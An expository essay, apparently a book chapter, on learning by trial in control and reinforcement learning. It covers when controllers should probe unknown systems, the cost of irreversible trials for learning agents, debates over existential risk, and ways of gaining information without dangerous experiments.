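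Engineers have seen adaptive controllers that don't deliberately disturb the system work well for a long time and then burst into oscillation, as Brian Anderson described in 1985. While the system is quiet, the data contain little information, and the controller's estimates drift without visible effect until the loop becomes unstable. The large swings then provide enough information for the estimates to recover, and the system becomes quiet again.

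Newer controllers choose their disturbances more carefully. The predictive controller in *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) first plans a course that keeps the state within its constraints, then looks for the most informative perturbation that still respects them. It can measure information in several ways, including persistent excitation.

### When probing does not pay

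These examples might suggest that a controller facing an unknown system should always probe. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, proves that in one basic problem it never should. The system is

*x*(next) = *ax* + *u* + *w*,

starting from *x* = 0. An adversary chooses the disturbance *w*, which is never larger than 1 in either direction, and also the constant *a*, which can be anything between −Δ and Δ. The controller wants to keep the largest deviation that ever occurs as small as possible. Ho shows that the best it can guarantee is 1 + Δ.

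With Δ = 3, the guarantee is 4. Suppose the adversary first pushes *x* from 0 to 1. This reveals nothing about *a*, because *a* was multiplied by 0. The controller has no reason to push either way, so it does nothing, and the adversary can send *x* to 3 × 1 + 1 = 4. Only *a* = 3 could have produced a jump that large, so the controller now knows *a* exactly. It applies *u* = −12, and from then on only the disturbance affects *x*.

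If the controller had begun with a probe of 0.5, the first push could have taken *x* to 1.5, and the next step could have taken it to 3 × 1.5 + 1 = 5.5. The system multiplies the probe before the controller can use the information from it. Ho's optimal controller instead learns only as a by-product of counteracting disturbances. It keeps track of which values of *a* fit the data and acts as if the middle one were true.

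In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) reaches a different result for a related problem. His optimal controller adds a random term to its input until it has enough data. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) also finds a random exploratory term in the optimal policy.

The results are compatible because the unknowns and the criteria differ. In Ho's problem, the effect of the input is known exactly and only *a* is unknown, and *a* can be learned whenever the state is away from zero, whatever the controller does. In Rantzer's problem, it is known how the system moves by itself but not how it responds to the input, and as he points out, nobody can study that response without using the input. Ho counts only the worst deviation, so later gains can never compensate for a probe. When losses add up over time, as in the machine example, later gains can make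 up for the loss a probe causes. A system should therefore probe when it is uncertain about its own effects and can tolerate a temporary loss. If the uncertainty is about what the environment does by itself, or if one large deviation would be fatal, watching and reacting may be better.

### Learning while the system runs away

In the laboratory, an experimenter can return a system to its starting point after each trial. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that simple kinds of exploration can succeed under those conditions, but that a controller in a single ongoing trial cannot count on returning to a known state. If the system is also unstable, the deviation grows with every step spent on learning, and it can become very large before the controller has learned the system's rules, which the data-rate theorem takes as known.

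Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove a lower bound on this loss for linear systems with *d* variables. The controller gets a single run without resets and starts without a rule known to keep the system stable. For any control method, there is a system on which the method's regret grows exponentially with *d*. This holds even if there is no noise and the controller can push every variable directly and with unlimited force.

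The proof uses a system whose rules are random. In each step, the controller learns how the system responds in at most two new directions of motion. If the system has 800 variables, the controller has seen at most 200 of the 800 directions after 100 steps. Part of the state therefore always moves in a way the controller could not have predicted or cancelled, and with high probability the square of that part at least doubles in each step. After 100 steps the squared deviation exceeds 10²⁹, whereas a controller that knew the rules would have brought the system to rest in one step.

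Chen and Hazan also give a method whose cost is roughly the same exponential size. It applies enormous inputs, each large enough to drown out disturbances and the effects of earlier inputs. It then calculates a stabilising rule from the responses and waits for the state to shrink before optimising. They leave open whether a controller could do as well with smaller inputs.

Tsiamis and colleagues found a different source of difficulty. They assume that deviations do not grow exponentially, so the system is not running away, and they limit the average power of the inputs. Their hard case is a chain of *n* variables in which the controller can push only the last one. Each link passes on a fraction μ of the signal, and the variable that needs stabilising is at the far end. Its link may work in either direction, so the controller has to learn a sign, as in the case of the wrongly wired heater.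 To find a stabilising rule with a chance of failure of at most δ, it needs at least

*N* ≥ (1/2*S*) × (1/μ)^(2*n* − 2) × ((1 − μ)/μ)² × ln(1/(3δ))

samples, where *S* is the limit on the average power of the input. With μ = 1/2, *S* = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 250,000 samples for a chain of ten variables and 260 billion for a chain of twenty.

The bound limits the product of *N* and *S*, so the controller can disturb the system gently for a long time or violently for a short time. Inputs ten times as large could need only a hundredth as many samples. The bound also assumes that noise enters only at the far end of the chain, where it masks the faint signal without shaking the other links. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and the assumption that deviations do not grow exponentially. Noise shakes every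 part of its systems, so identifying their rules can be easy. But the paper gives pairs of systems that become almost identical as the number of variables grows, and no single linear control rule can stabilise both systems in a pair. In simulations with only one unknown number, the data needed for a 90 per cent success rate still grew exponentially with the number of variables.

These bounds all describe the worst case. Recent work finds milder requirements by learning only part of the system. Parts that settle by themselves need no control, so a controller can concentrate on the unstable patterns of motion, called unstable modes. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that a system's state can grow very large while the controller identifies the whole system. It gives a method that works even if the controller cannot observe the whole state, and whose data requirement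 depends on the number of unstable modes instead of the total number of variables. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) learns a control rule directly on the unstable part, with a data requirement that grows with the square of the number of unstable modes.

This does not contradict Chen and Hazan, because almost all the modes of their random system are unstable. The improvement is large for a system such as a power grid with thousands of variables and two or three dangerous oscillations. Tsiamis and colleagues caution that, in such results generally, a bound that looks mild can contain constants that grow exponentially, especially when the inputs barely affect the part that needs control.

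### Probing a fishery

Outside engineering, some of the best-known arguments for deliberate probing come from fisheries. One, made by Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn in "Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems" (1976), is that managers who hold a fish stock at the size they believe is best collect data only about that size. They will never find out whether a larger stock would produce more fish.

Suppose a stock of *x* thousand tonnes produces a yearly surplus of

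*rx*(1 − *x*/*K*),

which the fleet can catch without changing the size of the stock. Here *K* is the size the stock would reach without fishing and *r* is its growth rate when it is small. The stock now stands at 100 and yields 30 a year. This fits *r* = 0.6 and *K* = 200, in which case the present stock is already the most productive. It fits *r* = 0.4 and *K* = 400 equally well, and then a stock of 200 would yield 40 a year. Keeping the stock at 100 will never settle the question.

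If managers let the stock grow to 150, the first theory predicts a surplus of 22.5 and the second 37.5. The fleet must first give up 50,000 tonnes of catch, although those fish are still in the sea. If natural variation in the yearly surplus has a standard deviation of 15, it takes about eleven years at the new level to decide between the theories with a 5 per cent risk of error. If the first theory is true, the fleet loses about another 80,000 tonnes in that time.

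In this case, whether a probe might damage the stock depends on its direction. Managers could also probe by fishing the stock down to 50, which would please the fleet at first. The theories then predict 22.5 and 17.5, a difference only a third as large, so the test would take nine times as long, and the stock would spend those years much closer to collapse. If managers instead leave more fish in the sea, most of the loss falls on the people who catch them, and their opposition is one reason why managers have carried out few such experiments. In 1997 Walters reported that of 25 plans he had worked on for adaptive management of rivers and coasts, only seven had led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed.

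Australia's North West Shelf provides a real example. Taiwanese trawlers began to work there in the early 1970s. Over the following years the valuable emperors and snappers became scarce, while the less valuable threadfin breams and lizardfish became more common. Keith Sainsbury and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, considered four explanations:

- Each kind of fish was responding to fishing independently.
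- The breams and lizardfish were holding down the emperors and snappers.
- The emperors and snappers had been holding down the breams and lizardfish, which multiplied once the trawlers had removed their rivals.
- The nets were tearing up the sponges and corals among which the emperors and snappers live.

The records did not show which of these explanations was right, because the fishing, the fish and the seabed had all changed together. The answer mattered because a trap fishery could catch the valuable fish and leave the seabed largely intact, but it would make sense only if those fish could recover. Sainsbury compared the expected value of several plans, including plans to experiment first, and managers divided the shelf into zones. They closed one to trawling in 1985, closed a second about two years later, and left a third open. Research ships surveyed the fish and the seabed in all three.

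In the zone closed first, emperors and snappers increased, and so did small sponges and other small seabed animals. Where trawling continued, the fish and the seabed animals both declined. These results made the habitat explanation more likely but did not rule out the others. Each treatment had only one zone, so a local change unrelated to trawling could have caused some of the difference, although the second closure gave a partial check. A camera on a research trawl also showed that the net dislodged about 90 per cent of the large sponges it hit. Moran and Stephenson, using different gear and a different method, later measured a loss of only about 16 per cent of large seabed animals per tow. The evidence that trawling damages the seabed is therefore stronger than the evidence for how quickly it does so.

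The experiment required surveys and meant forgoing catch in the closed zones. It also required the open zone to keep losing sponges so that it could serve as a comparison, and large sponges grow so slowly that they had hardly recovered after five years of closure. The information still proved useful, and managers afterwards developed trap fishing and confined trawling to part of the shelf.

### Trials that outdate earlier results

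If the habitat explanation is right, the trawlers changed the shelf that their catches provided information about. The early catches showed what the shelf could yield with its sponges in place, but by the 1980s much of it had lost its sponges. Every trial takes time and leaves some trace, so an old result may come from an environment that no longer exists.

Trying to learn more from each trial can make this problem worse. Suppose that each trial of the machine described earlier also wears it, which shifts the gain at random with a variance of 0.01*u*². If the operator always uses an input of 1, the variance of her estimate of the gain before each trial settles at about 0.105. With an input of 5, it settles at about 0.285. The larger input lets her measure the gain much more precisely, but the extra wear adds more uncertainty than the better measurement removes.

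A trial can also mislead without changing the environment permanently. Gaines (1972), in *The learning of perceptual-motor skills by men and machines*, observes that each way of behaving confines the learner to part of the environment, which he calls a *sub-environment*. Someone who always follows the left-hand wall of a maze, for example, may see only one region of it. Knowledge gained in the sub-environment created by bad control may be useless, or even harmful, under good control.

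Gaines tested this with a task in which people had to keep a spot in the middle of a screen by pressing two buttons. The spot responded sluggishly, and the buttons swapped effects after every press. Beginners soon drove the spot to the limits of its range, where the system behaved differently than it did near the middle. Some learned nothing when they practised only on the full task. They learned very well when an automatic trainer steadied the system at first, and made the task harder when their errors were small and easier when they were large. Simple learning machines failed and succeeded under the same conditions as people. The trainer kept the learners in the part of the environment where their trials were relevant to the skill they needed, without telling them the answer.

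A trial also changes the learner. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article, distinguishes a controller that can learn any one of several tasks from one that can still learn the others after learning the first. A shoe that has moulded itself to one foot is of the first kind. Even a successful trial can use up such a system's ability to adapt.

### How long a trial must last

Ashby considered the best duration of a trial in his journal in 1957. A trial that ends too soon can mislead the learner. For example, a shower's temperature may approach its new level with a time constant of ten seconds. When someone turns it up, 39 per cent of the change has arrived after five seconds and 95 per cent after thirty. A bather who judges the tap after five seconds will turn it too far.

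Early results can favour the wrong policy. A fleet that doubles its effort catches more fish at first, whether or not the stock can sustain it, and a fleet that cuts its effort catches fewer. Managers who judged each policy after one season would always choose more fishing. Noise also lengthens trials, because halving the uncertainty of an average takes four times as many observations. *Adaptive Control Theory* lists three ways to decide when to stop a trial: after a fixed time, when the behaviour itself meets some criterion, or as soon as the result is clear. Stopping when the result is clear saves the most time, but only if the learner knows how long the delays are.

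An unstable system also limits how long a trial can last. Suppose that under a bad setting a deviation starts at 1 and grows by 10 per cent in each step. It stands out from the noise once it passes 3, and the system fails at 10. The deviation takes 12 steps to pass 3 and 25 to pass 10, so a trial must last at least 12 steps and no more than 24. Two bad settings in a row, held for 12 steps each, take the deviation to 9.8, so a third would make the system fail. If the deviation doubles in each step instead, it passes 3 after two steps and 10 after four, so the system fails during the second bad trial.

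## When a trial cannot be undone

Engineers can usually stop a machine that has run out of control, repair it and start again, but an animal that passes the outer limit of an essential variable dies and can make no more trials. Although the fatal trial shows conclusively that one way of behaving fails, the animal can no longer store or use that result.

### How small risks add up

If each exploratory act has a 1 per cent chance of destroying an agent, the agent's chance of surviving *n* such acts is 0.99^*n*, which is about 37 per cent for 100 acts and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure performance by multiplying chances of survival in this way, whereas most learning theory adds up rewards. They point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and in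 effect try every possible behaviour.

The two-armed bandit with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 shows what happens when that assumption is false. An efficient learner tries the worse arm about 450 times in the first 10,000 trials. If each of those tries had a 1 per cent chance of destroying the learner, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of surviving all 10,000 trials. The number of such tries grows without limit, however slowly, so the learner would be certain to be destroyed eventually.

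To have any chance of surviving forever, the agent must explore less and less. Suppose it explores at step *t* with probability *p*ₜ. Then

*P*(survival) = (1 − 0.01*p*₁)(1 − 0.01*p*₂)(1 − 0.01*p*₃)…,

which is greater than zero only if the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite. With *p*ₜ = 1/*t* the sum grows without limit, and the agent is doomed. With *p*ₜ = 1/*t*² the sum is about 1.64, and the agent has a 98.4 per cent chance of surviving forever. But it then makes only 1.64 exploratory acts, on average, in its whole existence. If one such act in ten would reveal some useful fact, there is an 84 per cent chance that the agent never learns it.

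An agent could also explore forever if each act were safer than the last and the risks shrank fast enough for their sum to stay finite. But it would have to know which acts were safer, and it can't learn this by trying the dangerous ones.

### Traps and ergodic environments

A *trap* is a set of states that an agent cannot leave and in which it cannot get good results. An environment is *ergodic*, in the sense relevant to exploration, if the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. A combination lock is ergodic because a thief who tries a wrong combination can try another.

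*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot in an environment that is not ergodic. The robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one for each step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. On a single trip, the direct route averages about 89 points and the safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route averages only 8,910 points over its whole life, however long its owner planned to use it. From the 23rd trip onwards, a robot that always takes the safe route has the higher average total.

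Baumann and colleagues mainly use "ergodic" in another sense, in which a stream of rewards is ergodic if the average that one agent receives over a very long time equals the average over very many agents at one moment. In their example, a gambler stakes everything on each toss of a coin, gaining 50 per cent on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails. The average wealth of a large group of such gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round, but one head and one tail together multiply a gambler's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, someone who started with 100 and had as many heads as tails has about 0.5 left, while the average over all gamblers is about 13,000 because a few of them are enormously rich. The policy therefore ruins nearly everyone who follows it, even though its average return is excellent and no single toss is a trap. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that practised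 a version of this game where it could choose how much to stake still ended up losing money.

### Being optimal in the long run

An agent in an unknown environment can't be optimal from the start, because it has to learn first. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether it could become optimal eventually, and gave the question two exact forms. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy is a weighted average of the rewards it will bring from now on, in which later rewards usually count for less. Write *V*ₜ for the value of the agent's own policy, given everything that has happened up to step *t*, and *V**ₜ for the value of the best policy from that point. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if

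*V**ₜ − *V*ₜ → 0 as *t* → ∞

in every environment of a given class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap disappears:

(1/*n*) Σ (*V**ₜ − *V*ₜ) → 0 as *n* → ∞,

where the sum runs from *t* = 1 to *n*. The weak definition lets the agent make serious mistakes forever, provided that they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Both definitions count an agent in a trap as optimal. Suppose an agent has to choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that takes the wrong door receives nothing, but neither does the best policy from there, so the gap is zero. *V**ₜ measures only what is still possible after the mistake. Regret measures the original loss, and it grows by 1 at every step.

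Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out and thought it unavoidable for learning in environments that are not ergodic. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives a more extreme example, an agent that destroys itself at the first step and still meets the definition from then on. The definitions are lenient because no learner could be sure of meeting a stricter one, since nothing distinguishes the doors beforehand. The difficulty disappears in environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that in such environments, under mild conditions on how the agent weights future rewards, a form of asymptotic optimality makes the average regret per step shrink to zero.

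The definitions are lenient about traps, but they demand a great deal of exploration. Lattimore and Hutter consider an environment in which the action *up* always brings a reward of 1/2 and the action *down* always brings 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of *down*, because each one lowers the value of its policy. In another environment, identical up to that time, a long enough run of *down* unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never discovers this, so it is not optimal there. Therefore, no agent that never chooses at random can be strongly optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate, at least when a program can also calculate the weights on future rewards.

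The argument need not apply to an agent that chooses at random. If its chance of exploring at each step is small and shrinking, its value can approach the best possible even though long runs of *down* still occur occasionally. The 2019 paper describes such an agent, called Inq, which is strongly optimal if it looks only a limited distance ahead.

### Why an optimal agent tries everything

This kind of exploration can trap the agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this into a general theorem about agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance.

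The No Heaven Assumption is that no course of action in the agent's actual environment brings a value approaching 1. The agent can still receive a maximal reward occasionally, even infinitely often, but not near-maximal rewards for almost all of the future it cares about. An agent that was already getting such rewards could stop exploring, because nothing could be better.

Suppose a strongly optimal agent often passes a certain lever. It has pulled the lever five times without benefit and never pulls it again. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth pull, and from then on gives a reward of 1 forever. If a program can simulate the real environment, a program can simulate this one too, so it belongs to the class. The agent never makes the sixth pull, so it sees and does the same things in both environments, and its value stays below 1 in both. But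 whenever it passes the lever in the second environment, the best policy has a value of 1. The gap between the two values never closes, so the agent cannot be strongly optimal.

The agent must therefore pull the lever a sixth time, and the same argument applies after each further pull. It also applies to longer plans. For any plan that a program can carry out and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent must follow the plan from that situation infinitely often, for any chosen number of steps. Cohen and colleagues call this the Try Everything Lemma. "Everything" includes plans that appear fatal on all the agent's evidence, since such a plan might still lead to heaven.

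Call an event, such as the agent's destruction, *accessible* if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some plan has at least a fixed chance ε of causing the event within a fixed number of steps. If an event is accessible, the agent follows that plan infinitely often. Its chance of following the plan *N* separate times without causing the event is at most (1 − ε)^*N*, which shrinks to zero as *N* grows. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

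If the agent is never destroyed, destruction must have become inaccessible to it, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent *incapacitated*. The word is reasonable for an agent that acts in the physical world. For example, an automatic pilot that could not crash the aeroplane by any sequence of commands would no longer be flying it. The word would be misleading for a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself.

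For weakly optimal agents the conclusion is slightly weaker. Either the event happens, or the agent no longer spends a lasting share of its time in situations from which it could cause the event. Both versions of the theorem apply to known agents, including one based on Thompson sampling and two that seek information. Cohen and colleagues add that the theorem holds for these agents even without the No Heaven Assumption.

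They also mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it troubled him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something enormous all his life. The theorem concerns an agent that must settle such questions.

### Whether the theorem asks too much

The proof depends on worlds such as one where the sixth pull of a lever brings permanently high reward. An obvious objection is that no sensible designer wants an agent that does well in such worlds. A learner that could rule them out would not have to keep pulling the lever.

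The complaint is fair, but ruling out strange worlds is not always enough. Even in an ordinary two-armed bandit, an efficient learner must keep occasionally trying the worse arm unless it has further knowledge. A learner that has an arm with a success rate of 0.6 and knows that no arm does better never needs to try another. That knowledge would have to come from a source other than the dangerous trials, as a child's knowledge of heights comes from its parents and its inborn fear.

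Cohen and colleagues reply that they chose a very wide class because they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, which does not consist of a small number of fully visible states. They do not recommend asymptotic optimality either, so the complaint counts more against that goal than against the theorem. They present the theorem as a reason for safe exploration research to seek a different goal, and they propose an agent that leaves its exploring to a mentor.

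The theorem also concerns only what happens in the limit, not how soon it happens. An agent that explores at step *t* with probability 1/*t*, at a 1 per cent risk of destruction each time, has an 87 per cent chance of surviving a million steps. Its chance of survival falls to a half only after more than 10²⁹ steps. Someone who needs a robot for twenty years could reasonably ignore such a distant threat.

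But the promised benefit may be just as remote. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that any finite number of steps is irrelevant under these definitions, so an agent can put off learning for any finite time. An owner who doesn't care about the limit therefore has no reason to fear the theorem or to want the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues also point out that exploring with probability 1/*t* may fail to reveal something that shows only at exponentially spaced times. If an opportunity exists only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent takes it only once on average, even over infinite time, and there is a 29 per cent chance that it never does.

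### Agents that stop exploring

The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. A *Bayes-optimal* agent starts with a probability for each environment it thinks possible, revises these probabilities as it learns, and chooses the policy with the highest expected value. It explores only when it expects exploration to lead to higher value. The best-known example is Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and more to the simpler ones. In 2010 Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, by showing that it eventually stops exploring.

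Cohen and colleagues show how this happens in a simplified case. Action A always brings a reward of 1/2. Action B brings 0 before some unknown step *i* and 1 from that step on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the possibility that B never starts to pay, and a probability of

1/[2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)]

to each starting step *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it.

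At step 0, the probability that B already pays is 1/4. If the agent tries B once, then keeps to B if it pays and to A if it does not, the expected value is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.5875.

Always choosing A is worth only 0.5, so the agent should explore early in its life.

Suppose now that it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that B never pays rises to 102/103. Even if B were certain to pay at the next attempt in every remaining case, another try would be worth at most

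102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. (The 0.45 is one step without reward followed by A forever.) The agent will never choose B again. By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 would already have been enough. A more patient agent, for which each reward counts 0.999 times as much as the one before, might go on for longer, but a failure at step 999 or later would stop it too.

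The agent still assigns about a 1 per cent chance to B one day producing a reward. If it does, the agent will receive half the reward it could have had for the rest of time, and will never find out. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) traces the problem to discounting, because an agent that gives less weight to later rewards has to start collecting rewards before it has explored enough.

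Stopping was sensible in this example given what the agent believed, but with other starting beliefs it can be absurd. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes "dogmatic" priors, under which an agent expects disaster if it departs from a given routine, so it keeps to the routine as long as the routine brings some minimal reward. Such an agent might predict every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and miss all the others, although random guessing would get half of them right.

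Bayes-optimality does not guarantee caution either. Suppose an agent earns 1/2 at every step, and believes that pulling an untried lever has a probability *p* of earning it 1 at every step from then on, a probability *q* of destroying it, and otherwise no effect. Ignoring the step it spends on the pull, it expects to gain *p*/2 and lose *q*/2 per step, so it pulls whenever *p* is greater than *q*. If its estimate of *q* is much too low, the pull may destroy the agent before it can correct the estimate. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, and in a dangerous world it often would be. But the quality of that decision depends on the agent's beliefs about the risk, which it has to form before taking it.

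### When society makes the trial

Societies also have to decide whether to try things that might be irreversible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal loss that one can endure, and a recession is an endurable loss for a country. He called a risk *existential* if it threatens the whole of humanity and would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His argument against trial and error can be set out in five steps:

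1. People can learn from a disaster only if enough of them survive it with the means to act on the lesson.
2. An existential disaster leaves nobody in that position.
3. So nobody can learn to prevent existential disasters by living through them.
4. Our instincts and institutions for dealing with danger developed through disasters that humanity survived, such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, so we can't simply rely on them here.
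5. We therefore need to foresee such disasters and act beforehand, at a cost.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had attacked the demand for foresight years earlier. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, objected to the rule that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error. He developed the argument in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). It runs roughly as follows:

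1. Nobody can know all the results of a new action in advance.
2. A rule that requires such knowledge therefore forbids everything new.
3. Technology becomes safer mainly because people find and correct the errors in earlier versions, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected.
4. Existing dangers continue in the meantime, and resources spent on preventing imagined disasters are not available for dealing with unexpected ones.
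5. The rule therefore makes life more dangerous.

These conclusions are compatible. Bostrom's covers only dangers that would end or permanently cripple humanity, and Wildavsky never claimed that people should learn about those by experience. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accept that where the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky asked for a balance between anticipation and *resilience*, the ability to overcome difficulties after they occur, and favored guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. According to its publisher, Routledge, *Searching for Safety* also grants that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but holds that learning from error is usually better.

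People disagree about how many dangers fall under the exception and how anyone could tell. Some think none do. In an essay for IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, the sociologist Steve Fuller argues that humans lack the power to annihilate humanity but are strong enough to recover from the errors of normal science and technology. If he is right, people could not bring about what Bostrom's second premise describes. But past recoveries are poor evidence for his view, because only societies that survived their disasters can look back on them.

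Wildavsky's case depends on errors staying small. If one factory tries a new boiler and it explodes, the other factories learn from the accident and the system as a whole becomes safer. Ashby's systems similarly adapted quickly when a failure in one part did not disturb the others. In 2024 AEI, a think tank in Washington, applied the argument to artificial intelligence and concluded that open-source AI should be a cornerstone of any safety strategy, because parts of a system must face risks if the whole is to adapt. This follows only if a failure in one part stays there. With a self-spreading virus, or any technology whose first serious failure could reach everyone, no unharmed part of the system would be left to learn from the failure.

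The two men also trusted theory to different degrees. Wildavsky wrote that if experience is too dangerous, only theory is left, and theory can supply an endless list of evils that might occur. The first atomic bomb test, in 1945, supports both sides. Some people had feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, so banning the test on that ground would have been a mistake. But Bostrom counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created, because people have to act on the best estimate available at the time, and that estimate left some doubt. If the test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to learn from it.

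Experience is also a slow way to show that a fatal outcome is rare. To be 95 per cent confident that a certain kind of trial destroys everything less than once in a thousand times, people would have to survive about 3,000 of them. If the chance were one in a thousand, they would have a 5 per cent chance of surviving that many.

Even so, the risk of an irreversible error does not always justify doing nothing. Suppose a society already faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction every year. A new technology has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying it at once, but otherwise reduces the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000. Over a century, the society has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving without the technology and 98 per cent with it. Wildavsky's fourth premise therefore applies even to existential risks. But somebody has to estimate the 1 in 100 chance without repeated trials.

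Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, examined how the United States had handled dangers of this sort, including toxic chemicals, nuclear power and research with recombined DNA. They agreed that trial and error suits such problems badly, because the trials can affect billions of people, the damage can last for centuries, and errors take a long time to show. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful, for example, took about twenty-five years to accumulate. They expected to find that regulators had failed, but they found no catastrophe and a surprisingly intelligent set of strategies. Regulators protected against the worst outcomes first, sometimes proceeded on pessimistic assumptions, and tested for harm where they could instead of waiting for experience to reveal it.

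This is evidence that a society need not choose between forbidding new technologies and waiting for them to fail. It is weaker evidence that the strategies worked, and Morone and Woodhouse themselves raise the possibility of luck. Even with a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year, the chance of getting through twenty-five years without one would have been 78 per cent.

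## Getting the information without the dangerous trial

A regulator who feeds a new pesticide to mice learns something about its dangers before any farmer sprays it. The mice suffer any harm from the trial, and the result applies to people only as far as people resemble mice. Other substitutes for a dangerous trial work in much the same way, because the information they provide usually comes from errors that harmed somebody.

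### Knowledge that ancestors paid for

Many young animals stop at the edge of a drop even though they have never fallen. In experiments that the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk published in 1960, newly hatched chicks and day-old goats refused to walk onto strong glass with a deep drop visible below it. Natural selection had supplied the information that drops are dangerous, because animals without this caution died more often before breeding.

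The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out in 1957 how many deaths such a lesson costs. Let *p* be the proportion of animals that have the inherited caution, *N* the size of the population, and *s* the extra risk of early death for an animal without it. In the simplest model of inheritance, each generation suffers *sN*(1 − *p*) extra deaths, and *p* rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*). That makes *N*/*p* deaths for each unit by which *p* rises. Adding these up from the starting proportion *p*₀ to 1 gives a total of

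*N* ln(1/*p*₀).

The total number of deaths does not depend on the extra risk *s*, because a smaller risk only spreads the same deaths over more generations. If a single animal in a population of 10,000 has the caution at first, its spread requires about 92,000 deaths.

The chick gets the result without going through the trial itself, but the result is not guaranteed to be right. Selection favours whatever did better on average in past environments, and a reflex does not change when the environment does. Sea turtles hatch at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the low horizon, which for millions of years was the sea. On a beach with hotels, the hotels are often brighter, and the hatchlings crawl inland and die. Selection might eventually correct the reflex, but only through many more deaths.

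Inherited caution can also make an animal avoid something safe. The glass in Gibson and Walk's experiment would have held the chicks, but a chick that always refuses to step onto it never finds this out. The reflex prevents the one trial that could correct it.

### Trials inside a model

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism can carry in its head a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions. It can then try several actions in the model and perform only the best. Karl Popper later described the advantage as letting our hypotheses die in our place.

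The philosopher Daniel Dennett placed this ability in a series of four kinds of creature. *Darwinian* creatures are born with fixed behaviour, and natural selection tests the whole animal. *Skinnerian* creatures try different actions and repeat those that bring rewards, which works well unless an early action kills them. *Popperian* creatures first test possible actions in an inner model. *Gregorian* creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools that others have made, including words and maps. A person who reads "danger of death" on an electricity pylon benefits from other people's trials.

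The information in a model has to come from earlier trials, inheritance or other people. Running the model brings out consequences of that information, which can be very valuable, but adds no new facts about the world. Suppose that a hiker who weighs 80 kilograms wants to cross a ravine on a plank. She loads it with up to 60 kilograms of stones and finds that it sags by 1 millimetre for every 10 kilograms. Her model predicts a sag of 8 millimetres under her own weight, but the plank breaks at 70 kilograms. However many times she imagines the crossing, her model will predict that the plank holds, because her tests stopped at 60 kilograms and didn't show where it breaks.

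Her six measurements fit a plank that breaks at 70 kilograms as well as one that breaks at 200. The model is unreliable at the loads she avoided because it includes no measurements at those loads. A table of timber strengths would help her, but people had to break a lot of timber to compile it.

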